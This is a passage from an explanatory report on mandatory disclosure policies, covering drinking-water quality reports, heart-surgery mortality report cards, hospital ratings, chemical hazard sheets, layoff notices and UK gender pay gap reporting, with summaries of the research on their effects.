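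Baker and colleagues describe the 33% as consistent with the Massachusetts result, but the two similar percentages come from different thresholds. In Massachusetts, the effect appeared at the threshold where mailing became compulsory. When Baker and colleagues tested that threshold nationally, they found a fall of only 0.004 violations a year, which they could not distinguish from zero. The margin of error allows a fall of at most about 20%, half the lowest Massachusetts estimate for health violations. Using a second model that combined all the thresholds, they found that mailing reduced health violations, but only by about an eighth.

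The 33% result is also uncertain because it disappeared when Baker and colleagues left out utilities serving 10,000 people or more and allowed for a curved relationship between size and violations. They suggest that larger utilities may account for much of the response. Those utilities also had to mail their reports, so mailing may matter more than the direct test indicates.

The underlying records are also poor. Federal auditors estimated that states correctly reported only 76% of health violations to the EPA. Random gaps make a real effect harder to detect, and the comparison is biased if small utilities' violations are more likely to go missing, or became so after 1998.

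Baker and colleagues could not check for oversampling. Collecting the paper files for Massachusetts alone had taken a year, and nobody could do the same for 46,900 utilities. This is a serious gap, because about 84% of the health violations in their data concerned microbes, the type that extra samples can hide. They did test whether utilities avoided bacterial violations by adding more chlorine, which kills germs but leaves chemical byproducts that may cause cancer. They found no sign of this, but the test was weak because byproduct violations were very rare, and regulators did not yet limit some byproducts of other disinfectants.

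The two studies together make it likely that the reports reduced recorded violations. It is uncertain how much of the reduction reflected cleaner water and how much depended on mailing the reports.

### A response before the first report

The timing of the improvement is the best evidence that managers acted in anticipation of disclosure. In the national data, the effect at the 500-person threshold was already present in 1998, although customers did not receive a report until 1999, and it stayed about the same through 2001. No customer could have complained about published violations in 1998, but managers knew that anything they recorded that year would become public. Weil and colleagues likewise cite the Massachusetts study as evidence that water agencies acted preemptively.

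Nobody appears to have reliably measured what share of customers read the reports, but the reports' flaws make a large readership unlikely. Sri Vedachalam and William Nicholas analyzed 268 reports and found that utilities of every size scored poorly on accessibility, according to the Environmental Policy Innovation Center's *Poor accessibility of water utilities' consumer confidence reports*. People who commented on the EPA's 2024 revision complained that the tables were full of contaminants the utility had not found. Households buy more bottled water after some violations, but they may have learned of the problem from an urgent notice or the news rather than the report.

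In *Full Disclosure*, Fung, Graham and Weil expected the policy to lose its effect over time, because utilities gained little from disclosure and no strong citizen groups used the reports. The effect did not fade in the first four years, which suggests that a discloser may keep responding to a public report even if few people read it. The data end too early to show whether utilities eventually stopped responding.

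### What moved the managers

Bennear and Olmstead have favored two different explanations. In *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, a commentary on the Massachusetts results, they leaned toward a political explanation, in which utilities that mailed reports may have reduced violations to avoid angering the public. They thought an internal explanation unlikely because utilities already reported every violation to the state, so managers learned nothing new from compiling the figures for customers.

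In the national study, they and Baker thought it more likely that managers had learned how to prevent violations and improved their procedures than that they had responded to political pressure, for two reasons. The effect did not vary consistently with the local population's income, race, education or presidential vote, though they would have expected political pressure to be stronger in some places than others. The improvement also lasted.

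Neither reason is decisive. The researchers had figures only for whole counties, which can differ greatly from the area a utility serves. Clean water is also popular with voters of both parties, so a manager could fear complaints anywhere. Fear of voters could also produce a lasting improvement, because a utility that bought better equipment for that reason would keep it as long as a utility that bought it for any other.

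The size thresholds are also evidence against the internal explanation. Every utility must compile a report, including those with fewer than 500 customers. If compiling the figures were enough to focus managers' attention, utilities above and below 500 customers should have improved. The threshold affects how easily other people can see the results. Managers of the smallest utilities may take less care over a report that nobody is likely to request, but that would still mean managers of larger utilities take more care because they expect other people to see theirs.

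The evidence therefore makes lost sales an unlikely cause of the first year's improvement and rules out readers' complaints. It cannot separate the fear of complaints, the fear of trouble from elected officials, and a manager's embarrassment at publishing bad figures, because all three would begin before publication and grow with the expected audience. Comparing public utilities with private ones would help, since managers of private utilities do not answer to voters in the same way. Embarrassment would be harder to isolate, because a manager can feel it whether or not anybody complains.

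### Pledges to cut toxic releases

Factories responded in a similar way to the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 to make manufacturers publish how many pounds of listed chemicals they release. Residents and home buyers barely used the figures, yet some companies promised large cuts before the first publication. Weil and colleagues cite research by James Hamilton showing that some chemical companies also began reducing pollution before the public and press responded. Regulators then began using the data, which gave companies another reason to worry about a bad figure. The size of the real reductions is disputed. Fung and colleagues note that some manufacturers may have switched to unlisted and perhaps more toxic chemicals, while others only changed their definitions or estimating techniques.

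Internal attention is a more plausible explanation for these companies than for the water utilities. Some of the companies learned their own totals only because of the law, while water managers already knew about their violations.

### The 2024 revision

In 2018 Congress told the EPA to make the water reports clearer and more frequent. The agency missed its October 2020 deadline, the Natural Resources Defense Council sued, and the EPA issued the final rule in May 2024. As of July 2026, MassDEP's guidance listed January 1, 2027 as the effective date of the changes.

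Each report will have to open with a short summary that includes any violations. Some commenters on the proposal objected that this would erode consumers' confidence. Utilities may replace the tables of contaminants with clearer graphics, and they must provide more information about lead. Utilities serving at least 10,000 people must deliver a report twice a year. The second delivery requires a new report only after a violation or a high lead or copper result, according to the association of state drinking-water administrators (ASDWA, 2024).

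A less visible part of the rule may matter more for judging whether the reports work. States currently send the EPA a list of violations, and an internal review in 2009 found that the federal records of health violations were only 61% accurate. Under the new rule, states must also send the test results behind those violations every year, along with the number, dates and locations of the samples. Researchers who obtained these data could check nationwide whether utilities that reported no violations had cleaner water or had taken extra samples.

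## Report cards on heart surgeons and hospitals

In December 1990, New York State's health department published the share of bypass patients who had died at each hospital that performed the operation. In bypass surgery, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood around a blocked heart artery. Pennsylvania published figures for both hospitals and individual surgeons in November 1992.

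Heart surgery patients have more at stake than diners choosing a restaurant, and unlike water customers, they can in principle choose another provider. Few used the report cards, but surgeons and hospitals responded anyway. Researchers still disagree about whether those responses left patients better off.

### How New York came to name its surgeons

New York at first released figures only for hospitals. The newspaper Newsday sued under the state's freedom-of-information law to get the figures for individual surgeons. Chassin, Hannan and DeBuono (1996), giving the health department's account in *M.D.'s Describe Concerns About Public Release of Outcome Statistics*, write that the department resisted because most surgeons perform too few bypasses in a year for their patients' death rates to be stable. The department lost, and Newsday published the figures in December 1991.

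Doctors were angry. The department's advisory committee of heart specialists voted overwhelmingly to recommend that hospitals hide each surgeon's identity in the data they submitted. In 1992 the two sides compromised. The department would combine three years of data and name only surgeons who had performed at least 200 operations at one hospital in that time.

### Observed and expected deaths

Raw death rates are unfair to surgeons who take the hardest cases. Both states therefore used risk adjustment, which compares the number of patients who died with the number expected to die given their age and illnesses. Analysts estimate each patient's risk from the records of all bypass patients in the state, then add up the risks of a surgeon's patients to get the expected number of deaths.

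In this invented example, two surgeons each operate on 200 patients in a state where 2.5% of bypass patients die.

| | Surgeon A | Surgeon B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a 1% risk of death | 150 | 190 |
| Patients with a 7% risk of death | 50 | 10 |
| Expected deaths | 5.0 | 2.6 |
| Observed deaths | 6 | 4 |
| Raw death rate | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Observed ÷ expected deaths | 1.20 | 1.54 |
| Risk-adjusted death rate | 3.0% | 3.8% |

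The last row is the ratio above it multiplied by the state average. Surgeon B has a lower raw death rate but a worse record after risk adjustment, because so few of B's patients were at high risk of dying.

Risk adjustment only covers what the database records. Suppose that five of A's higher-risk patients are much frailer than their records suggest, with a 30% risk of death instead of 7%. If A had refused to operate on them, expected deaths would have fallen by only 0.35, but actual deaths would have fallen by 1.5 on average:

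(6 − 1.5) ÷ (5 − 0.35) = 0.97.

A's risk-adjusted rate would drop from 3.0% to 2.4%, moving A from worse than average to slightly better than average even though A's surgery had not improved. Surgeons can game the rating by selecting patients in this way because they examine the patient, while the analysts see only a list of diagnoses.

*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) gives two more reasons why a surgeon might avoid very sick patients, even if the database were complete. First, weaker surgeons may look nearly as good as the best ones on easy cases, so they can hide their weakness by taking only those. Second, a few deaths from bad luck could ruin a surgeon's reputation. A surgeon of average skill with five expected deaths would have eight or more about one time in eight, and sick patients add more to this uncertainty than healthy ones do.

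Hospitals could also exaggerate their patients' illnesses to raise the expected number of deaths. To guard against this, New York compared samples of the submitted data with medical records every year from 1992. Chassin and colleagues reported no significant difference between expected death rates based on the hospitals' data and those based on the audited data. These audits cannot detect patient selection, because the records of the patients who did have surgery may be accurate.

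### Why patients seldom used the reports

Schneider and Epstein (1998) surveyed Pennsylvania patients who had recently had bypass surgery. Only 12% knew about the state's report before their operation, and fewer than 1% said the ratings had a moderate or major influence on their choice of surgeon or hospital.

Patients usually rely on a cardiologist, or heart specialist, to diagnose the problem and recommend a surgeon, so the reports could have worked through these doctors, much as mortgage data worked through campaign groups. But in an earlier survey by Schneider and Epstein, published in 1996, 87% of the Pennsylvania cardiologists surveyed said the report had little or no influence on their recommendations.

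Most New York cardiologists still made little use of the reports after two decades of publication. In *Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists*, Brown, Epstein and Schneider (2013) surveyed cardiologists in the state in 2011. Although 94% knew about the reports, only 25% said the reports had a moderate or substantial influence on their referrals, and 71% had not discussed them with any patient.

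Fung and colleagues list several obstacles to hospital report cards: hospital stays are often unplanned, location and insurance limit where patients can go, and patients prefer the advice of doctors, family and friends. Unplanned stays are probably the least important obstacle for bypass surgery. Dranove and colleagues note that the operation is elective in the vast majority of cases, so patients usually have some time to choose. The main obstacle was probably that patients were used to leaving the choice to a doctor who did not consult the report cards.

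Chassin and colleagues found no movement of patients between hospitals. Hospitals with death rates significantly above the state average treated 8.7% of New York's bypass patients in 1989 and 9.5% in 1993. The share treated at hospitals with rates significantly below the average rose only from 15.7% to 17.0%.

### Signs that some patients moved

Other researchers found that the reports did affect demand. Mukamel and Mushlin reported in 1998 that highly rated New York hospitals and surgeons gained market share. According to a Commonwealth Fund summary of later research, the published death rates also influenced which surgeons managed-care organizations contracted with. These organizations are insurers that steer patients toward selected doctors, so the reports could affect even patients who had never heard of them.

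Using New York data from 1991 to 1999, Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004) found in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets* that hospitals identified as poor performers lost relatively healthy patients to competitors and later improved. This looks like a complete action cycle, although it covers only the poor performers.

It may also explain why Chassin and colleagues found no effect. They counted all bypass patients together over four years, and a modest loss of healthier patients at a few hospitals would barely change the total. Healthier patients also have the most time to shop around. Still, these results don't show that hospitals improved because they had lost patients, since a hospital identified as a poor performer would have been embarrassed even if every patient had stayed.

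Ashish Jha and Arnold Epstein studied 31 New York hospitals from 1989 to 2002 and concluded that patients could greatly reduce their risk of dying by choosing a top performer. According to the Commonwealth Fund, they saw no real evidence that patients did so. But surgeons with poor ratings were more likely than others to change professions. Their departure could save lives if the ratings were right, though Epstein warned that the wrong surgeons might be labeled as poor.

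### Which patients got surgery

Deaths after bypass surgery fell in New York once the reports began, and early studies credited the reports. But the death rate among surgery patients can fall because surgeons operate better or because they operate on healthier people. Dranove and colleagues found a way to tell which had happened.

They studied people insured by Medicare, the federal program for older Americans, from 1987 to 1994. Their main group was about 1.8 million heart attack patients, including those who did not have surgery. Surgeons can choose whom to operate on but have almost no control over who is hospitalized with a heart attack. If the reports had improved care, heart attack patients as a whole should have done better in New York and Pennsylvania than in other states.

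The researchers measured how sick patients had been beforehand by the amount spent on their hospital care in the previous year. The table shows how this amount changed between 1990, before the reports, and 1994.

| | New York and Pennsylvania | Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack patients | +8.5% | +8.6% | +9.4% |
| Bypass patients | −7.0% | −1.6% | +0.1% |

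The health of heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but bypass patients became noticeably healthier in the two states with reports. A difference-in-differences model that also controlled for hospital type estimated that the severity of bypass patients' illness fell by about 4% to 5%.

A heart attack patient's chance of having a bypass within a year rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, from an average of 13.1%. All of the increase was among patients who had not been in the hospital during the year before their heart attack. The other patients, about 29% of the total, became less likely to have angioplasty, in which a doctor opens the artery with a small balloon, although the reports did not cover that procedure.

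Healthier patients had slightly fewer readmissions for heart failure. Among the sicker patients, these readmissions rose by about two percentage points (the overall rate was 9.4%), and repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.4 points. Deaths in this group rose by 0.8 points in one version of the model but did not rise significantly in another. Hospital spending rose by about 4% for the average patient, though this increase was not significant when the researchers compared the two states only with their neighbors.

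The reports had one clear benefit. After they began, teaching hospitals in the two states treated sicker heart attack patients than before, which suggests that more of the hardest cases were reaching hospitals equipped for them. Dranove and colleagues still concluded that the reports did more harm than good in their first years.

### Objections to the finding of harm

In 1998, researchers at Duke University had reached a much more favorable conclusion about New York. According to California Healthline's *Cardiac Care*, they found no evidence that access to bypass surgery had declined, and results had "improved markedly." The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since Dranove and colleagues also found that the total number of operations rose. When they looked only at people who had surgery, as earlier researchers had, they too found that the death rate fell, by about one percentage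 point, which they attribute to the healthier mix of patients.

In Schneider and Epstein's 1996 survey, 63% of Pennsylvania's heart surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients. Surgeons who disliked the report cards had a reason to exaggerate, but the cardiologists were describing other people's behavior.

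The size of the harm is harder to accept, because lost operations alone could not plausibly explain it. For every 100 sicker patients, there were about 1.6 fewer angioplasties and hardly any change in bypasses, yet about two more readmissions for heart failure. Dranove and colleagues also point to delays, since about 2.3 fewer patients in every 100 had a diagnostic heart catheterization within a day of admission, and suggest that hospitals became more cautious in ways the data did not record. Both explanations are reasonable, but something else that changed in the two states at the same time could have contributed.

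Dranove and colleagues checked for some of these causes. They still found a shift toward healthier bypass patients and a rise in heart failure among sicker ones when they compared New York and Pennsylvania only with neighboring states, and when they allowed for the two states having already been on a different trend. Their data covered at most the first four years, so they could not observe long-run effects. For example, good surgeons might later have worked to improve their skills, and weak ones might have stopped performing the operation.

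The evidence for patient selection is therefore fairly strong, but the estimate of how much it hurt sicker patients is less certain. In 2013, Weil and colleagues cited the study as an example of how disclosure may discourage hospitals from admitting high-risk patients.

As a remedy, Dranove and colleagues proposed publishing results for everyone with a given illness instead of everyone who has a given operation. If a hospital refused to operate on a frail heart attack patient and the patient died, the death would still count in the hospital's results.

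### What surgeons learned about their colleagues

Some hospitals responded by finding out what they were doing wrong. One New York hospital with a poor record discovered that it was rushing emergency patients into surgery before stabilizing them. In 1992, 11 of its 42 emergency bypass patients died. After the hospital changed its procedures, none of 54 died in 1993. Chassin thought publishing the figures would not have achieved this without help interpreting them. The improvement did not depend on patients going elsewhere, though this is only one hospital, and supporters of the program chose to publicize its success.

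Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, tested how common such a response was. After a bad report, a surgeon might improve to keep patients or because it is unpleasant to learn that colleagues do better. Either motive would lead surgeons with bad reports to improve, so a simple comparison before and after publication can't separate them.

The two pressures vary from surgeon to surgeon, and Kolstad used this variation. He used patients' choices in Pennsylvania to estimate how strongly demand responded to the published records, and then calculated from this how much each surgeon stood to gain by lowering their patients' death rate. Surgeons with several competitors nearby stood to gain more because they had more patients to win or lose.

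For the other motive, Kolstad needed to measure how much surgeons learned from the report. They already knew how many of their own patients had died, but not how many would have died in the care of an average colleague, which the expected death rate shows. The new information was therefore the difference between what surgeons could have worked out for themselves and how they actually compared with their peers.

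Report cards can push surgeons to improve because they might gain or lose patients, or because they learn how they compare with their colleagues. Kolstad found that surgeons' response to the comparison was about four times as large as their response to the financial incentive. The two can be separated by comparing surgeons who have the same published death rate and face the same local competition, but differ in what they expected. If one already suspected that the rate was poor for such difficult cases and the other is surprised, both have the same financial reason to improve. If the surprised surgeon improves more, the news about how they compare with colleagues is the likely cause.

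That ratio partly reflects how little patients used the reports, which left surgeons with little income at stake. It might be quite different in a market where patients switched readily. Chance also complicates the comparison, because a surprisingly bad year is often partly bad luck, so the next year is likely to be better anyway.

Professional pride is still a more convincing explanation for surgeons than for water managers, because surgeons learned something new from the figures. But a surgeon motivated by pride can improve the figures without improving care. Preparing patients more carefully and declining to operate on the frailest both lower the published death rate. Patients who followed the reports closely might not be able to tell which the surgeon had done, because they see the rate but not the patients the surgeon turned away.

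### Public and private reports in Wisconsin

If learning how they compare with their peers is enough to make surgeons and hospitals improve, a confidential report should work as well as a public one. A study in Wisconsin came close to testing this. In 2001 the Alliance, a cooperative of employers that buys health care in the Madison area, published safety ratings of 24 hospitals in a report called *QualityCounts*. No law required the report, so it was not targeted transparency in the strict sense, but hospitals could not opt out of being rated.

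Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2003), in *Does Publicizing Hospital Performance Stimulate Quality Improvement Efforts?*, randomly divided the state's other 98 general hospitals into two groups. Each hospital in one group received a confidential report on its own performance, and the other group received nothing. The researchers excluded seven hospitals with inadequate data, which left 115 in the whole study.

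The public report was unusually easy to use. It listed hospitals in order of performance and highlighted the best ones with a band of color. The Madison newspaper carried it as an insert, and employers sent copies to workers' homes.

Nine months later, the researchers asked hospitals which of seven measures they were taking to improve maternity care. Hospitals in the public report averaged 3.4, those with a private report 2.5, and those with no report 2.0. The gap was wider among low-scoring hospitals. Heavy bleeding after delivery was a major cause of low maternity scores, and 88% of low-scoring hospitals in the public report were working to reduce it, compared with 27% of those with a private report and 9% of those with no report.

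Managers acted on the report even when they disliked it. Those whose hospitals appeared in it were more critical of its validity than other managers, and those whose hospitals scored lowest were the most critical.

These answers came from the hospitals themselves, so Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (*Hospital Performance Reports*, 2005) checked the actual results two years after the public report came out. Of the eight hospitals in that report that had started with worse-than-expected maternity scores, only one still had such a score. Among hospitals that started equally badly, about two-thirds of those with private reports had not improved, and nearly as large a share of those with no report.

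Patients leaving for other hospitals played no visible part in this. The researchers examined 2,234 hospital stays by members of the Alliance's health plans and found no shift toward better hospitals or away from worse ones. Switching was difficult because more than 85% of the area's doctors belonged to groups tied to a particular hospital, so a patient who wanted another hospital usually had to find another doctor.

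The report did change what people thought. Before publication, 40% of the people surveyed could name a hospital that was not among the top performers. Soon afterward, 63% of those who had seen or heard about the report could do so, though the share fell to 46% after two years. Hospital managers had correctly predicted that the report would affect their public image but not their market share.

Hospitals have practical reasons to protect their image. Those in the area raised an average of $250,000 a year from donations, and a poor reputation can make it harder to recruit doctors and nurses. Donors and job applicants are also users of the report, but Hibbard and colleagues did not measure whether any of them acted on it, so hospitals may have responded to a fear of losing support without losing any.

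The study's main weakness is that the researchers did not randomly choose the hospitals for the public report. All 24 were in the Alliance's area, where employers had already been pressing for better care. The groups were similar in size and performance at the start, but hospitals near Madison may have been more ready to respond.

The result also depends on one large regional hospital in the public report. When Hibbard and colleagues gave more weight to larger hospitals and more precise scores, the public and private groups improved by about the same amount, and both did better than hospitals with no report. The public group lost its lead because that one hospital's rating fell. Without that hospital, the public group was again clearly ahead. Excluding a hospital after seeing that it weakens the result is risky, so the advantage of public over private reports is less certain than the comparison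 of low-scoring hospitals suggests.

The researchers did assign private reports at random, so the comparison between private reports and none is more reliable. In the weighted analysis, hospitals with private reports improved significantly more than hospitals with none, which suggests that feedback has some effect even when nobody else sees it. But the private reports seem to have made little difference among the worst performers.

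This is consistent with Kolstad, because professionals may care about falling behind their peers mainly when their peers can see it. The report that showed Pennsylvania's surgeons how they compared with their colleagues was published, so those colleagues could read it too. Wisconsin's private reports also contained less information about how similar hospitals had done.

### Later evidence on public reporting

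More recent findings are mixed. A 2013 study summarized by the Commonwealth Fund found that Wisconsin physician groups improved on many measures, including cholesterol control and breast cancer screening, after an initiative began publishing the results. The groups said they could act on only some measures and had to choose priorities. Many of the measures record whether patients received recommended care, which a doctor can usually change more directly than a death rate.

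Patient selection seems to have continued where states published death rates for individual procedures. Joynt and colleagues (2012) compared heart attack patients on Medicare in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which reported deaths after angioplasty, with patients in nearby states that did not. In 2010, 37.7% of patients in the reporting states had the procedure, against 42.7% in the nearby states. Overall death rates did not differ significantly. Doctors in the reporting states may have been avoiding some procedures that would not have helped, or the harm to some patients may have been too small to detect in the average.

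Medicare's reports came closer to the remedy that Dranove and colleagues had proposed. From 2007, its website, Hospital Compare, gave death rates for all patients admitted with certain illnesses, beginning with heart attack and heart failure, whether or not they had an operation, so a hospital could no longer improve its figure simply by refusing to operate. But in a 2016 study of Medicare patients, Joynt and colleagues found that deaths from the reported conditions, which had already been falling, fell more slowly after publication began.

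## Disclosure to workers: chemical hazards, layoffs and pay gaps

People spend far more time with an employer than with any restaurant or hospital, so they have good reason to want to know which chemicals they handle, whether their plant is about to close, and how the company pays women and men. But workers can't act on this information as easily as diners can switch restaurants after seeing a C hygiene grade. A worker worried about a solvent has to find another job or demand a change at work, and such demands usually require a union or a manager willing to listen.

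American regulators required hazard sheets for workplace chemicals in 1983, Congress required advance notice of plant closings and mass layoffs in 1988, and Britain has required larger employers to publish the gap between men's and women's pay since 2017. The first two requirements did little for workers. The third appears to have narrowed the pay gap, almost entirely by slowing the growth of men's pay.

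### Chemical hazard sheets

The U.S. Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) wrote the 1983 rule. A company that makes or imports a chemical must find out whether it is hazardous. If it is, the company must label the container and write a hazard sheet to send with the first shipment. The sheet is typically one to five pages long and covers the chemical's properties, its dangers and how to handle it safely. Employers who buy the chemical must keep the sheet where workers can read it and train them to use the product safely. Employers therefore use the chemical maker's disclosures and also make disclosures to their own workers.

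Many of the sheets were wrong. Kolp, Williams and Burtan's *Assessment of the accuracy of material safety data sheets* describes how an industrial hygienist and an occupational physician checked 150 of them against standard references. Fung and colleagues report results for the 134 sheets whose ingredients the reviewers could identify.

| Area | Share of sheets with accurate information |
|---|---|
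| First aid | 76% |
| Protective equipment | 47% |
| Exposure limits | 47% |
| Health effects | 37% |
| All four | 11% |

The 11% sounds worse than it is, because a sheet had to be right four times to count. If errors in one area had no connection with errors in another, even fewer would have passed:

0.76 × 0.47 × 0.47 × 0.37 = 0.06.

Most sheets got something right, and three-quarters gave sound first-aid advice. But workers had no way to tell which parts were accurate, and the information they needed most, on health effects, was the least accurate.

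*Occupational Safety & Health* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, describes an earlier study that included 16 companies whose products contained a chemical known to cause cancer in animals. Most left this off their safety data sheets, although the rule required it. OSHA was unlikely to catch them because it usually looked at sheets only after they had reached a workplace. When it found a mistake, it wrote to the manufacturer asking for a correction, but it kept no central record of these letters and so could not identify companies that repeatedly made mistakes.

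Workers understood about 60% of what the sheets contained, according to three studies that Fung and colleagues cite. Workers with more education understood more, but even master printers with an average of three years of college understood only about two-thirds. In the auditors' survey, 55% of employers who received sheets thought most of them were too technical for their workers, and about 32% thought most were too technical for managers. One small manufacturer complained that "you have to be a chemist or physicist" to follow them. Each chemical company also chose its own wording and layout, so learning to read one company's sheets was of limited help in reading another's.

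In a 1999 study of 160 workers, three-quarters said they had changed their habits because of the sheets, though only a third consulted them at least half the time. These results probably show the policy at its best. Fung and colleagues point out that all the documented cases in which disclosure and training made a difference came from unionized workplaces, where a union could explain the information and press for changes. But more than 90% of American private-sector workplaces had no union.

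Job seekers were in a worse position because employers kept the sheets inside the workplace. Even an applicant who obtained them would have struggled to compare employers, since each sheet covered one product and there was no total for the workplace or scale for comparing dangers. In GAO's *Occupational Safety & Health* (1992), half of the large employers reported having 250 sheets or more. Someone choosing between two such plants might have had to read 500 sheets without learning which plant was safer.

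### Why some employers switched chemicals

About 30% of employers in the 1992 report said they had replaced a hazardous chemical with a less hazardous one because of something they read on a sheet. Fung and colleagues describe them as 30% of the employers surveyed, but the figure covers only those who appeared to comply with the rule. About half of all employers said they had never received a sheet, and 52% of the others were out of compliance. If only compliant employers switched, the share among all employers was much smaller:

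0.5 × 0.48 × 0.30 = 0.07.

Some of the others probably switched too, so the true share may be well above 7%. The 7% figure also depends on employers' own accounts of why they changed.

These employers had learned about the danger themselves, so their response did not depend on workers reading anything. More than half of the compliant employers said management's awareness of hazards had greatly improved. A company that buys chemicals can also often order a different solvent, a choice its workers lack. An employer that ignored a warning on file would be in a weak position if a sick worker sued, and Fung and colleagues suggest that fear of such claims may have prompted some of the switching. Companies that traded chemicals found the sheets useful enough that some manufacturers began writing them for harmless products as well.

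So the rule worked better between companies than between employers and workers. It is unclear whether it made workers safer. About 17% of the compliant employers believed it had reduced injuries, and most saw no difference.

The auditors had urged OSHA in 1991 to prescribe the sheets' language and layout. OSHA did much of this in 2012, when it adopted the United Nations' system for classifying and labeling chemicals. Sheets now follow a fixed order, and labels carry standard symbols. OSHA expected the change to cut costs and make the information better and more consistent, according to the trade magazine ISHN.

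A common layout makes a safety data sheet easier to read but doesn't ensure that it is accurate. A campaign group's study of more than 650 sheets, reported in BlueGreen Alliance's *New Analysis Finds 30% of Chemical Safety Data Sheets Tested Include Inaccurate Hazard Warnings*, suggests that errors are still common. Its 30% figure is not comparable with the earlier ones because the reviewers used different tests. *NanoSafe III* summarizes work by Eastlake and colleagues, who examined 67 sheets for nanomaterials after the 2012 rule and judged 36% unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable. Suppliers often reused the sheet written for the ordinary form of the material, which can behave differently.

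The *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall* found fewer than 10 studies on whether people remember the new warnings. The new sheets still describe one product at a time, so job seekers have gained very little.

### Sixty days' notice

Layoff notices are much easier to understand, and their importance is clear to the workers who receive them. A 1988 American law requires employers with at least 100 workers to warn them 60 days before closing a plant or laying off a large part of the workforce.

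By then, however, management has made its decision. Fung and colleagues found few documented cases of an employer changing its plans after a union or town learned of them. Workers' usual threats, to strike or quit, put little pressure on an employer that already plans to close a plant or cut staff.

The notice does not create other jobs either. Many of the workers Congress had in mind had spent most of their careers at a single car, steel, rubber or textile company and had little experience looking for work. They also had to look while still working.

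Research shows that workers given notice of a layoff were somewhat more likely to move straight into a new job. But the notified workers who did become unemployed stayed unemployed longer than those who had received no notice. This seems odd, since a warning should not make it harder to find a job.

One possible explanation is that the notice period removes the most employable people from the group. Suppose that 100 workers lose their jobs without warning, and that 20 find work after two months and 80 after six. Their average spell of unemployment is:

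(20 × 2 + 80 × 6) ÷ 100 = 5.2 months.

Now suppose they get two months' notice. The 20 find jobs before the plant closes, while the other 80 make no progress until they can search full-time. The average spell among those who become unemployed rises to six months, although nobody is worse off. These figures are invented, but John Addison and McKinley Blackburn found in 1997 that people searched less intensively during the notice period than others did after losing their jobs. After correcting for this, Addison and Blackburn found that workers with and without notice left unemployment at similar rates.

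Many workers never received a notice. Addison and Blackburn had earlier compared surveys from before and after the law and found that fewer than 15% of displaced workers reported formal notice in either period. According to federal auditors, employers gave notice in 2001 for 717 of the 1,974 closures and mass layoffs that the law covered. That is 36%, and only about two-thirds of those notices were on time:

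0.36 × 0.67 = 0.24.

In about three-quarters of cases, workers did not get the full 60 days' notice, although some employers may have given them pay instead. No agency enforces the law, so workers have to sue. The law is therefore a poor test of what 60 days' notice could do if everybody received it. Such notice might help more people find work, but it would still reach them after the employer had decided to lay them off.

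### What British employers publish

British employers with at least 250 staff must calculate their pay gap each April and publish it within a year, both on their own websites and on a government site where anyone can compare employers. The first deadline was in April 2018. The rule covers about 10,500 firms a year, which are only 0.4% of British firms but account for 40% of employment.

The press and the government usually quote the median gap, which is the difference in hourly pay between the middle-ranking man and the middle-ranking woman as a percentage of the man's pay. Employers must also publish the gap in average pay, the gaps in bonuses, the proportions of men and women who get a bonus, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale.

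An invented company shows how to read these numbers. It employs 100 men and 100 women, and pays every manager £30 an hour and every clerk £15. Sixty of the men are managers, but only 30 of the women. The men average £24 and the women £19.50:

(24 − 19.50) ÷ 24 = 19%.

The median gap is 50% because the middle-ranking man is a manager and the middle-ranking woman a clerk, even though no woman earns less than a man in the same job. A high figure alone does not show the cause. *The Impact of Mandatory Gender Pay Gap Disclosure in the UK* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) stresses that it can mean that men hold more of the senior posts, that women choose lower-paid roles or leave early, or that the employer is breaking the law on equal pay.

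This company could close its pay gap by promoting women, or by hiring an outside firm to do the clerical work, which would leave only managers on its payroll.

Employers calculate their own pay gaps. *Wage responses to gender pay gap reporting requirements* (Blundell, 2021) cites an estimate that 10% to 15% made errors in their first reports, and notes that suspiciously many reported a median gap of exactly zero. Law firms could leave out their partners, who are usually their best-paid people. The regulator checked that employers had filed reports but did not check the numbers. Still, by 2020 it considered that every covered firm had reported, a far better record than that of the American layoff law.

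### Comparing firms on either side of the line

The cut-off at 250 employees gave researchers a comparison group, as the size thresholds for water reports had. Duchini, Simion and Turrell (2020) and Blundell first used it in separate studies, then combined their work in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality* (Blundell, Duchini and colleagues, 2024).

They used an official survey of payroll records that covers 1% of British employees. Their difference-in-differences analysis compared how women's pay changed relative to men's after the rule took effect in firms just above the threshold and firms just below it. They followed people who stayed with the same employer, so a firm could not produce the result just by hiring well-paid women.

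The table shows Blundell's original results on the left and the combined study's on the right.

| | Full-time workers, 2012–2019 | All workers, 2013–2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of firms compared | 150–349 employees | 200–300 employees |
| Pay gap before the rule | 8.6% | 16% |
| Narrowing of the gap | 1.6 percentage points | 3 percentage points |
| Share of the gap closed | 19% | 19% |
| Effect on men's pay | −1.4% | −2.9% |

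The matching 19% is partly a coincidence, since the two gaps were very different to begin with. The two results also aren't independent confirmations, because both come from the same payroll survey.

Nearly all of the narrowing came from slower growth in men's pay, while women's pay hardly changed. Before the rule, men in the covered firms of the combined study earned about £16.10 an hour and women about £13.52, a gap of £2.58. The rule left men's pay 2.9% lower than it would have been without it, or about 47p an hour for a man on £16.10. That would cut the gap by 18%, to £2.11. Men's pay still grew, but more slowly, because employers increased their bonuses by less and, for a time, promoted fewer of them.

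The result held up in several checks. Pay had followed similar paths in the two groups of firms before 2018, and Blundell and colleagues found no effect when they tested cutoffs at other firm sizes. But the estimate for the gap is not very precise. It loses statistical significance when they use some wider ranges of firm size, although the slowdown in men's pay remains. It also shrinks, and becomes indistinguishable from zero, when they include people who joined or left as well as those who stayed.

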